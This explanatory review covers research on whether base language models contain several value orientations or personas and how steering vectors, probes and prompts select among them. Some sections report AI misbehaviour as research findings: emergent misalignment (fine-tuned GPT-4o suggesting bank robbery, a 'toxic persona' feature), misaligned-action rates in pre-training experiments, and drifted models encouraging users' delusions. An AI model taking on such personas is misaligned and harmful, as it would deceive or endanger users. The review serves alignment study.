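# Several value orientations in one pre-trained language model: the evidence and the means of steering among them

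## What does it mean for one model to hold several value orientations?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers make one by training a neural network on an enormous collection of books, web pages, forum threads and code. The people who wrote that collection disagreed about religion, politics, money and how to bring up children, and a network that predicts all their writing well has to continue a sermon as its preacher would and a union pamphlet as its author would. Researchers who study the internals of such networks can therefore ask whether one model contains several sets of values, each coherent in itself, and whether someone with access to those internals can select one.

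### From predicting text to answering questions

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a network learns only to predict text. A network that has had only this stage is usually called a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a short story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story, Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference, and David, who secretly wants the same job, gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, the network has to keep track of what each character wants. Marks and colleagues use the term "personas" for the characters that a model can write as, including real people and participants in a forum thread as well as fictional characters.

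Post-training then uses example answers or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant, called an instruct model, which is the kind most people use. Post-training uses far less text than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 used 5.93 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in pre-training and 45 billion in post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1. The ratio doesn't measure how much post-training changes the model's behaviour, since a small amount of text of one consistent kind can change it a lot.

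Evidence from an instruct model therefore may not hold for the base model it was trained from, and much of the available evidence comes from instruct models. Sometimes researchers can't test the base model. *Olmo 3* (2025) points out that the developers of Qwen 3 32B never released its base version. The Olmo developers publish every stage of their models. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), three lines of post-training start from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation and one that uses reinforcement learning alone. Model families like this let researchers run the same test before and after post-training.

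### Activations and directions

The network turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one after another. The numbers the layers compute are the model's activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list a residual stream: every layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back in. If *h* is the list before a layer and *f* is what the layer computes, the list after it is *h* + *f*(*h*). The list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. This also makes outside intervention possible, because a researcher can add a list of numbers halfway up the stack and the layers above will process it as if the layers below had put it there.

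A list of numbers is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, and a direction in that space is a candidate for a concept. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain the reading-off geometrically: drop a perpendicular from the point to the line, and where it lands tells how strongly the concept is present. The idea that networks store concepts in this way is the linear representation hypothesis. Written out, it treats an activation as a sum

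*h* ≈ *a*₁*c*₁ + *a*₂*c*₂ + *a*₃*c*₃ + …

in which each *c* is the direction for one concept, each *a* is the amount of it, and most of the amounts are zero for any given text. Models appear to use many more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) accordingly asks only that they be nearly so.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. For instance, several models place the days of the week on a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false", but accepts that a direction is a good approximation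 for some concepts over a useful range. The survey lists liberal versus conservative outlook among the linear cases, in the middle layers of three 7-billion-parameter models, at least one of which (Vicuna) is an instruct model.

The weak version has the opposite problem, since hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is definite only when it specifies the model, layer, feature and set of test texts. An experiment with the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained a small network only on records of games, then trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations) to recover the board. Probes for black and white pieces were 62 to 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "my" pieces and "your" pieces were 99 per cent accurate. The network did represent the board linearly, but using different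 features from the ones the researchers first tried. A search for "conservatism" in a language model could likewise fail because it tests for the wrong feature.

### What makes a set of values an orientation

A value orientation is a coherent set of priorities that applies across many questions, such as those of a religious tradition, a political camp or a character in a novel. Nearly everyone approves of both safety and adventure, but people differ over which matters more when the two conflict. In *Basic Human Values*, an overview of his theory, the psychologist Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations and serve as guiding principles. He holds that the order in which people rank these values characterises them as individuals. Schwartz (2022) adds that almost any act serves some values at the expense of others, so the relative importance of the competing values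 guides what people do.

The theory names ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle according to whether pursuing one helps or hinders pursuing another. Achievement and power are neighbours because personal success tends to strengthen a person's standing over others, which helps them succeed further. Stimulation and tradition are on opposing sides because pursuing novelty undermines old customs. Two dimensions summarise the circle. One runs between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence, meaning concern for the welfare of others. Schwartz reports support for this structure in samples from 67 nations.

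The circle is useful for work on language models because it makes predictions about questions nobody has asked yet. If an attitude correlates most positively with one value and least positively with another, its correlations with the values between them should decrease steadily around the circle. Schwartz gives the example of more than 35,000 European Social Survey respondents who rated their agreement that gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. Agreement fell with the weight people gave to conformity and tradition, and rose with the weight they gave to hedonism and universalism. The theory describes people, and a network trained on their writing need not follow the same pattern, but it gives experimenters a standard of coherence developed independently of their experiments.

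### Three claims of rising strength

In the weakest sense, a model holds several value orientations if it can write from several viewpoints. One can give a base model the opening of a libertarian blog, then the opening of a papal letter, and read how it continues each. This provides some evidence, but good evidence requires more questions, on matters where the opening gives no hint. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, explain why in terms of prediction. A person's stand on one issue constrains their likely stand on a related one, so in a coherent set of answers each answer helps to predict the rest. Mahbub and colleagues suppose that pre-trained models encode a distinct profile for each population in their data. In their tests, a base model inferred a group's likely answers, and chat models then used those answers as examples. These tests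 provide evidence about the models' behaviour but not about their internal workings. Such tests also need to include a comparison with real people's answers, since a model that changes its answers when told to speak as a Nigerian may be reproducing a stereotype of Nigerians.

The next claim, about representation, is that the model's activations distinguish the viewpoints. Some difference in activations is guaranteed whenever the outputs differ, because the network computes its output from its activations. The claim therefore has content only if the same difference recurs across topics, so that whatever separates a traditionalist from a reformer on schooling also separates them on marriage and farm policy. The evidence for this is a linear probe that works on topics it was not trained on. The texts must also match in vocabulary and style, or the probe can score well by detecting words that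 one camp favours. Even a perfect score would not show whether the network uses the information the probe detects.

The strongest claim is causal, that changing a model's activations selects one viewpoint, which the model then expresses consistently across unrelated questions. To test this, a researcher can add a steering vector (for instance, the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of texts) while the model reads a neutral prompt, then ask about topics those texts didn't cover. The answers should shift together as expected for that orientation, rather than merely use a word such as "heritage" more often. The writing should also stay fluent, and a random vector of equal size should not produce the same shift.

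Success with a probe does not guarantee success with a steering vector. Lee and colleagues describe a proof by Park and others that the probe's direction and the steering vector coincide, given a suitable way of measuring angles. But the proof covers only the last layer, and only concepts that come in pairs of opposites, such as male and female. In the studies of sentiment and toxic language that the survey cites, steering worked best in the middle layers, which the proof does not cover. The causal claim about value orientations therefore needs its own experiments, and these must be run on base models if the claim is to apply to them.

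### Separate systems or one map

If the causal claim were true of some model, two quite different internal arrangements could explain it. The network might contain several value systems, each with its own mechanism, and the prompt would activate one of them. Or it might contain a single space of values, in which the values of a Stoic, a socialist and a stockbroker are different positions.

If the orientations are separate systems, an experimenter could disable one and leave the others intact. Strengthening one need not affect its neighbours predictably, and a point halfway between two need not mean anything. If the orientations share a map, a few directions should serve many of them, damage to one of those directions should disturb them all, and halfway points should yield moderate versions. Movement towards one value should also raise compatible values and lower opposed ones. In *Steering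 Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) used Schwartz's circle to build a test of this last prediction.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, come closest to the first picture. They ran a small set of texts for one persona through a model, scored each connection by its size multiplied by the average strength of the signal feeding into it, kept the highest-scoring connections and set the rest to zero. On Llama 2 13B, which they describe as a base model, the best version of this pruning gave the answers of a power-seeking persona 56.5 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent when they used a prompt instead. But the subnetworks were far from separate. For opposed Myers–Briggs personality types, the patterns of kept connections differed by only 0.75 to 1.34 per cent on average. Near the top of the network, the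 activations for two neighbouring types had a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction), and attempts to switch between those two types failed.

We can conclude little from either finding. The pruning procedure returns a subnetwork for any set of texts, so its success with a persona does not show that a part for that persona already existed in the model. The score also includes the size of each connection, which is the same for every persona, so the scoring method itself produces part of any large overlap between the subnetworks.

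Work on instruct models supports the view that personas are positions in a common space. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for many character types and found that they form such a space, whose leading dimension tracks how close the model is to its default assistant character. *Many Are My Names* (2026) breaks the activations of instruct versions of Gemma and Llama into separate features and finds that role-played personas retain a core of the assistant's features, then add content of their own from layer to layer. This is hard to reconcile with self-contained personas, but the shared core may be a product of post-training, which teaches a model to answer everything through one assistant character. A persona is also more than its values, and two characters might share a manner of speaking while wanting opposite things. Intermediate arrangements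 are possible too, and among the hypotheses that Beckmann and Butlin discuss is a common persona space in which some regions are stable.

### The model's output as a weighted mixture

Whatever the inside looks like, there is a convenient way to describe what comes out. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model trained on long coherent documents has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and that prompts work by way of the same inference. Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, applied the idea to personas. With a finite number of orientations, numbered by *k*, the probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is

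P(*y* | *x*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ(*x*) · Pₖ(*y* | *x*)

Here Pₖ is the probability that a writer of orientation *k* would give the answer, and *w*ₖ is the weight of that orientation given the prompt. The weights add up to 1. Each is proportional to the orientation's prior weight (its weight before any prompt) multiplied by the probability that a writer of that orientation would produce the prompt.

Suppose an orientation has a prior weight of 0.1, and a prompt is 20 times likelier under it than under the rest. The prompt changes the odds from 0.1:0.9 to 2:0.9, so the new weight is 2 / 2.9, or about 0.69. If writers of this orientation agree with some statement 90 per cent of the time and all other writers 20 per cent, the prompt raises the model's probability of agreeing from 0.27 to 0.68. A second passage, independent of the first and also 20 times likelier under the orientation, would raise the weight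 to 0.98. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) uses this two-way form for instruct models and treats steering as a change in the prior weights.

Choi and Li used the formula to choose example statements for a prompt, preferring those that were much more likely under the target persona than under the unmodified model. With three such examples, the instruct model Llama-2-chat gave the persona's answer 88.1 per cent of the time, against 65.5 per cent with none. GPT-J, the only base model they tried, reached 67.0 per cent, against 58.4 per cent with randomly chosen examples. The method helped both models, but 67 per cent on yes-or-no questions is far from reliable selection of the persona.

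The mixture describes the model's behaviour, and its terms need not correspond to parts of the network, since the same behaviour can have many causes. Xie and colleagues trained transformers and the older LSTMs, which have very different internal designs, on the same small artificial collection of texts, and both learned from examples in the prompt. Answers to a single question also don't determine what the components are. A model that answers yes half the time could be mixing components that always answer yes with components that always answer no, or it could have one component that gives either answer equally often. A second, related question in the same text distinguishes the two, because the answers match consistently only in the first case. This establishes the pattern of behaviour, but not whether the components are separate parts of the network.

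### Three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims for AI systems meant to serve a public that disagrees. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets.

- Overton pluralism means presenting the whole range of reasonable answers. The system sets out the case for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions and for leaving access as it is.
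- Steerable pluralism means faithfully adopting a perspective on request. Told to put access for people with limited mobility first, the system answers from that priority throughout.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent over the three options, so do the system's answers over many runs.

Steerable pluralism is the aim most relevant to selecting an orientation, whether by a prompt or by a change to the activations. Sorensen and colleagues require the response to be consistent with the chosen perspective or follow from it, so a change in the output is not enough. They also warn that broad labels hide differences among the people they describe.

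Distributional pluralism concerns the proportions in the mixture, but a model can match the overall distribution of views and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case with two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' views has the right weights in the formula but the wrong components, and it still produces the correct overall split of 50 to 50.

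## Does pre-training leave a model with many characters to choose from?

The persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026, is one widely discussed account of where a language model gets its different viewpoints. According to this account, a language model learns during pre-training to simulate the many characters in its training text, including AI systems. The account also holds that post-training refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, and that people who use a chatbot are mostly dealing with that character.

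Marks and colleagues do not claim that this is new. Andreas argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) that a model that predicts text has to infer the writer's beliefs and goals. In the essay *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous author janus distinguished the model from the characters it simulates. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) described chatbots as playing roles.

If the two claims are right, the ingredients of the Assistant should already exist in the base model. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) turns this into a test of how much of an instruct model's behaviour researchers can work out by questioning its base model. The persona selection model predicts that they can work out a lot of it, and the strong version of the theory predicts that they can work out all of it.

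### The evidence for persona selection

Some of the evidence comes from training GPT-4o, an instruct model, to write insecure code. The model also began to produce text about harming people when asked questions unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that a malicious character would respond to a request for help by supplying sabotaged code, so training on such answers makes the Assistant more like such a character. The effect disappears when the users in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code, which fits this explanation because a helpful character would also supply it.

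Other evidence comes from how assistants describe themselves. When someone asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, the answer mentions "our ancestors" and "our biology", as if a person had written it. This evidence is weaker, because popular articles about sugar use the same phrases and a model with no characters could have copied them.

The most direct evidence about base models comes from activations. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, few of which are active at once. When researchers train one on a base model and apply it to the instruct model made from that base model, the features typically still correspond to similar concepts. In one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1 per cent of the features were specific to the instruct model. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that linear probes detect emotion as well in base models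 as in instruct models.

Marks and colleagues warn that features a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it learns from scratch in post-training. Researchers would then find mostly reused features even if new ones were common. The warning also applies to the emotion probes, since a probe can only detect what somebody thought to label.

### Do characters explain everything a model does?

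Even if post-training selects a character, something else in the model might also influence its output. Marks and colleagues describe a range of opinions on this. At one end, the model is seen as a shoggoth, an alien creature from horror fiction, which wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own goals. At the other end, the model is seen as something like an operating system that runs the characters and has no goals, so any goal in the output belongs to a character.

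Post-training might produce a simple mechanism, called a router, that picks which character the model simulates. A router can cause behaviour that no character intends. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up, and the user would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know, although neither character had lied.

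Marks and colleagues report an experiment comparing the instruct version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base model. Each model continues a user's message saying that a coin will decide between two tasks, one that the Assistant tends to choose and one that it tends to avoid. The message breaks off just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words rather than the Assistant's. In one example, heads meant a problem about dice and tails meant help with poisoning a city's water. The instruct model wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 variants, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50 per cent.

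So the instruct model does more than predict a fair coin. But the result doesn't decide between the views, because it would come either from a shoggoth that had taken on the Assistant's preferences or from an operating system in which the Assistant's traits had leaked into other characters. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure which view is right. The base model's even split is also less informative than it looks, because the test measured the Assistant's preferences, and there was little reason to expect a base model to show those while continuing a stranger's message.

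### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues found their common space of personas in instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude, they listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive. They wrote five prompts telling the model to play each role and combined each prompt with the same 240 questions, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 responses per role. Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all, and Lu and colleagues discarded those that didn't play it. They averaged the activations in a middle layer over every token of the remaining responses. This gave one vector for each role, or two where the model had played it fully in some responses and partly in others, for a total of 377 to 463 per model.

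Principal component analysis finds the direction along which these vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining difference, and so on. It took 4 such directions to account for 70 per cent of the variance between roles in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Those are small numbers for hundreds of roles, as one would expect if the roles lie in a shared space. On 18,777 responses from ordinary chats, however, the persona directions accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance in the activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest mostly reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

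The researchers interpreted each direction by looking at which roles lie at its ends. The leading direction is nearly the same in all three models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. When a model answers as itself, its activations fall close to the consultants' end. On a scale where the roles span 0 to 1, they are 0.03 from that end, compared with between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end on the next nine directions.

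Lu and colleagues defined an Assistant Axis by subtracting the average of the role vectors from the average for the default character. Steering away from the Assistant along this axis made the models more likely to take on a role completely. When prompted to be an economist and asked about its origins, Qwen normally named the laboratory that developed it, but with steering it claimed to come from São Paulo.

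The models also move along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns in which another language model played the user. When the subject was coding or writing, the activations stayed in the Assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they drifted towards the other end of the axis. In separate case studies, models that had drifted encouraged a user's delusions or isolation. Lu and colleagues prevented this by keeping the activations above a minimum along the axis.

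The measurements of "drift" fit a quick reaction to each message better than a slow slide. The content of the user's latest message predicted much of where the next response would fall on the axis (*R*² between 0.53 and 0.77, where 1 is perfect prediction), but little of how far that response would be from the previous one (*R*² of 0.10). When a user in distress sends one emotional message after another, the model's position follows those messages.

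### Testing the map on base models

All of this describes instruct models. Lu and colleagues also ran two tests on base models, and both tests used something from an instruct model.

One of them used the base version of Gemma 2 27B. Lu and colleagues didn't have it play any roles. They gave it the responses that the instruct model had written, recorded its activations as it processed them, and repeated the analysis. The three leading directions matched the instruct model's with cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and the vectors for individual roles matched at above 0.99. (The 0.99 is probably less impressive than it sounds. Averages over so many tokens tend to have a large part in common whatever the role, and the analysis behind the lower figures removes that part first.)

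This shows that the base model distinguishes the roles when it processes their speech, and in nearly the same way as the instruct model, so post-training did not have to create the distinctions. But differences in the roles' vocabulary may account for much of this result. Because the instruct model wrote every role's words, the test doesn't show that the base model would produce these characters, or that characters it generated itself would differ in the same ways.

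In the steering test, Lu and colleagues took the Assistant Axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions while these continued openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 continuations of each opening at each steering strength (the number by which the axis is multiplied). Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants, fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose, and more traits such as kindness. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training.

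The borrowed direction clearly has an intelligible effect in a model that has had no post-training. This shows that the base model responds to the direction, but not that the model's own characters differ mainly along it, or how many other directions would work equally well. Marks and colleagues go further than the tests allow when they write that the same axis exists in the base models. The openings also prompted for jobs and traits, so the test gives little evidence of what the resulting characters would think of taxes or marriage.

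### Traits from a base model's own writing

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for instruct models, help to fill this gap. To make one, a researcher writes some prompts to elicit a trait, such as evil, and others to elicit its opposite, then collects the model's answers to the same questions under both. A second model filters out answers that are incoherent or don't follow the prompt. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of answers.

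Chen and colleagues made such vectors for evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the facts) and making things up. According to Marks and colleagues' summary of the results, adding a vector causes the corresponding behaviour, and prompts and training data both move the model along these same vectors. This supports persona selection because it suggests that training gives the Assistant traits that a prompt could also have produced.

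*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) extracted vectors from text that base models had written. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so the researchers replaced the prompt with a description of a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and the question with a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. They did this at 17 points in the pre-training of Olmo 3 7B, for four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

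Working vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pre-training. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The vector for evil reached its full effect early, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pre-training. The vectors also kept changing. The earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they already steered the finished instruct model. Most of these results held for a second model, Apertus 8B, although vectors for evil extracted during most of its pre-training had almost no effect on the instruct version.

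This is better evidence about base models than the Assistant Axis tests, because no instruct model wrote the responses used to make the vectors. But the effects are modest. On a scale from 0 to 100, the base model's continuations scored between 1 and 2 for evil without steering. Vectors from the character descriptions raised the average by 12.8 points, though scores varied widely between continuations. The evidence also covers only four traits, two of them about manner, which is far from showing the vast range of characters described in the persona selection model.

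### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

Researchers call the insecure-code result emergent misalignment, because bad behaviour spreads from a narrow training task to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for its cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first reproduced the effect by training the model on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, personal finance and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly. A version of GPT-4o without safety training behaved much the same, though it had also been trained to follow instructions.

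Wang and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on pre-training text and compared GPT-4o's features on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had increased the most. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one and kept the 10 that most strongly influenced misaligned answers while making no more than 10 per cent of the output incoherent.

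Wang and colleagues named the most effective of these features the toxic persona. Adding it to GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed them in the models with harmful training. In pre-training documents, the same feature is active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Training on bad advice about cars therefore seems to strengthen a type of character that was already in the model, as the persona selection model would predict. The street-lamp warning applies here as well, because they chose among features that their autoencoder had learned from pre-training text and so were unlikely to find a feature that existed only because of post-training.

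Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open instruct models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Steering Gemma 3 27B with a single feature produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after harmful training. In the other three models, they also steered with randomly chosen features, which almost never produced misaligned answers. Different effective features could produce different misaligned characters. In Gemma 2 9B, one led to megalomaniac declarations, another to strict rules about the morals of men and women, and another to calls for mass mobilisation.

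Vetter and colleagues then looked for the source of these features. They searched a million web documents, a stand-in for the models' undisclosed pre-training text, and found that the features responded most to stories about villains and domination. Training on those stories did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. A model can evidently contain features for villains, and train on more text about villains, without its Assistant becoming one. Perhaps this is because only the answers, which are given in the Assistant's place, are evidence of how the Assistant behaves.

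### Changing what pre-training texts say about AI

Stories about AI may affect the Assistant differently from other stories, since the Assistant is an AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested their influence by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters each, pre-trained on different versions of the same text. They trained the baseline model on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text and removed most discussion of AI from the second model's text. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes situations. The AI systems behave badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

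The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from, which the prompt presented to the model as an AI assistant. The synthetic documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. Tice and colleagues held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would generalise. The base models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

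| Pre-training text | Scenarios the added documents covered | Scenarios held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that extended to scenarios they didn't cover, while those about badly behaved AI had a small effect, limited to the scenarios they covered. The model had read nearly 2,800 documents about badly behaved AI for each covered scenario, so the rise from 45 to 51 per cent may be little more than repetition of what it had read.

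Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on added documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the baseline. The model trained on added documents about badly behaved AI also ended up below the baseline. One explanation Tice and colleagues consider is that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target. In this main comparison, more text about malign AI did not lead to a more malign assistant, although Marks and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that it does. It did in some variants where Tice and colleagues added the documents only late in training.

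Each version of the text was used in only one training run, so nobody knows how much the rates would vary by chance, and a choice between two written options is a crude measure of behaviour. Still, controlled experiments on base models are rare in this field, and these show that pre-training text can change how a base model portrays a given type of character. They don't show how many types of character the model has learned, because the scenarios measured only one, "an AI assistant". A model that usually makes this character behave well might still write a treacherous AI when a story calls for one.

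### Roles, styles and values

Characters in this research include jobs, manners and monsters, and not all of them come with values. Lu and colleagues' list of roles includes teenagers, bartenders and swarms, and their method averages activations over every token of a response, which captures style along with any values the character has. When they steered Llama and Gemma far away from the Assistant, the models produced mystical, poetic prose, which is more a style of writing than a set of priorities.

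The directions they found don't look much like conflicts between values either. In Qwen and Llama, the next direction after the Assistant one runs from collective beings such as hives to individuals such as teenagers. In Gemma, it runs from informal roles to systematic ones. The Assistant Axis isn't a scale of good and evil, because angels and demons lie at similar distances from the Assistant along it even though the demon gives harmful answers more often, but other directions on the map may separate them. Lu and colleagues leave it to future work to connect the map with profiles of preferences and values.

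Even an evil persona can lack a well-developed set of values. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the base model's evil continuations by motive, using a psychological scheme with four categories: harm as a means to something else, harm in response to a threatened ego, harm for the sake of an ideal, and harm for pleasure. Harm for pleasure became more common early in pre-training, while harm for the sake of an ideal, which comes closest to a coherent but repugnant morality, stayed rare. The researchers point out that the choice of prompts partly explains this, so a base model given the opening of a fanatic's manifesto might express that motive more often.

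Preferences are closer to values than manners are. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied preferences in two instruct models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, used the choices to score every task, and trained a linear probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. Then they prompted the model to play other characters and applied the same probe.

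In Gemma, an evil character's scores correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's. The probe's predictions for the evil character correlated at +0.24 with that character's actual scores, whereas a probe that had learned only the Assistant's tastes should have done about as badly as the −0.15. Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to the words of one task and subtracting it from the words of the other. Reversing the signs raised the chance of choosing the first task from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent, on average over six characters.

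At least in Gemma, then, the Assistant and the villain partly share a direction that roughly means "the current character favours this", but they differ in which tasks rank high on it. This is hard to reconcile with the characters having completely separate value systems. It also means that the shared direction can't be used to choose between characters. When Gilg and colleagues steered along it in open-ended conversation, the evil character became more evil, but the Assistant did not become evil. They also did not find a common set of preferences underneath all the characters, which one might have expected if a single agent, the "shoggoth", were behind them all.

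In Qwen, Gilg and colleagues found that steering had no comparable effect, and the probe did not transfer at all between the default Assistant and a version of the model trained to be a sadist. They suggest that characters may be more separate in larger models. Their experiments also tested choices such as a maths problem over a short story, which are fairly different from value judgements such as ranking tradition above freedom.

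## Can a pre-trained model answer consistently for different groups of people?

Pollsters have recorded how people in many countries and political parties answer hundreds of questions, so researchers can compare a model's answers for a group with those its members gave. This makes real groups a better test of value orientations than fictional characters.

### A superposition of perspectives

*Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) proposed that a language model is a superposition of perspectives, and objected to treating it as an individual with values of its own. The term comes from quantum mechanics, where a particle can be in several states at once until a measurement leaves it in one. In the analogy, the prompt is the measurement. Every prompt puts the model in some perspective, so nobody can question it without one. A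 perspective is broader than a persona, since a log file or a program written by thousands of programmers has a perspective without being a character.

Kovač and colleagues tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, an instruct model) with a questionnaire that measures Schwartz's ten values. Before each question they placed text with no obvious bearing on values, such as a conversation about chess or a Wikipedia paragraph about a genre of music. In another version they wrote the questions as computer code or in other text formats. They repeated everything with 50 orders of the answer options. Conversation topic and text format each significantly affected all ten values, and the music paragraphs affected all except power. The model gave less weight to benevolence, universalism and self-direction when the questions were written as C++ code than when they were written as chat.

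The shifted answers are good evidence that a questionnaire given in one context doesn't measure a fixed set of values. They are weaker evidence for a superposition of perspectives, which would require each context to produce a coherent set of values. Nobody knows how a C++ file should change a model's answers about benevolence, so there is nothing to check the shifted answers against.

A follow-up, *Stick to your Role!* (Kovač, Portelas and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the differences in values between simulated people persist when the topic of conversation changes. It had 21 base and instruct models play 60 Tolkien characters or 50 real people, and gave them the questionnaire after conversations on different topics. If one character values tradition more than another after a chat about jokes, the same should be true after a chat about chess. For the most stable model, an instruct version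 of Mixtral, the average correlation between rankings of the characters after different topics was only 0.43 for the Tolkien characters and 0.50 for the real people. The base model Qwen 72B reached 0.24 and 0.46. When the models had no assigned character, each model's ranking of the ten values was often more stable (0.84 for the same Mixtral model and 0.73 for Qwen 72B), and every instruct model was more stable than its base version.

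The preferences of newer instruct models still depend on context, although their overall rankings change less. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected 1.2 million choices between pairs of options from five instruct models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They presented each choice either on its own or as part of a writing task, such as a news article or a Reddit post. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task significantly altered preferences between countries in 37 per cent of tests, compared with 10 per cent when only the wording changed. Yet across all five models, rankings of 50 outcomes, from saving a life to owing money, had an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. The rates at which models would trade one outcome for another were less stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the rate was 2.47 times as high in one task as in another.

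Consistent with this, *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), which also tested instruct models, reports modest effects of wording. Across five versions of the prompt, scores on a Schwartz questionnaire varied by 9.3 per cent and choices in realistic scenarios by 2.5 per cent. The language of the questionnaire made hardly any difference.

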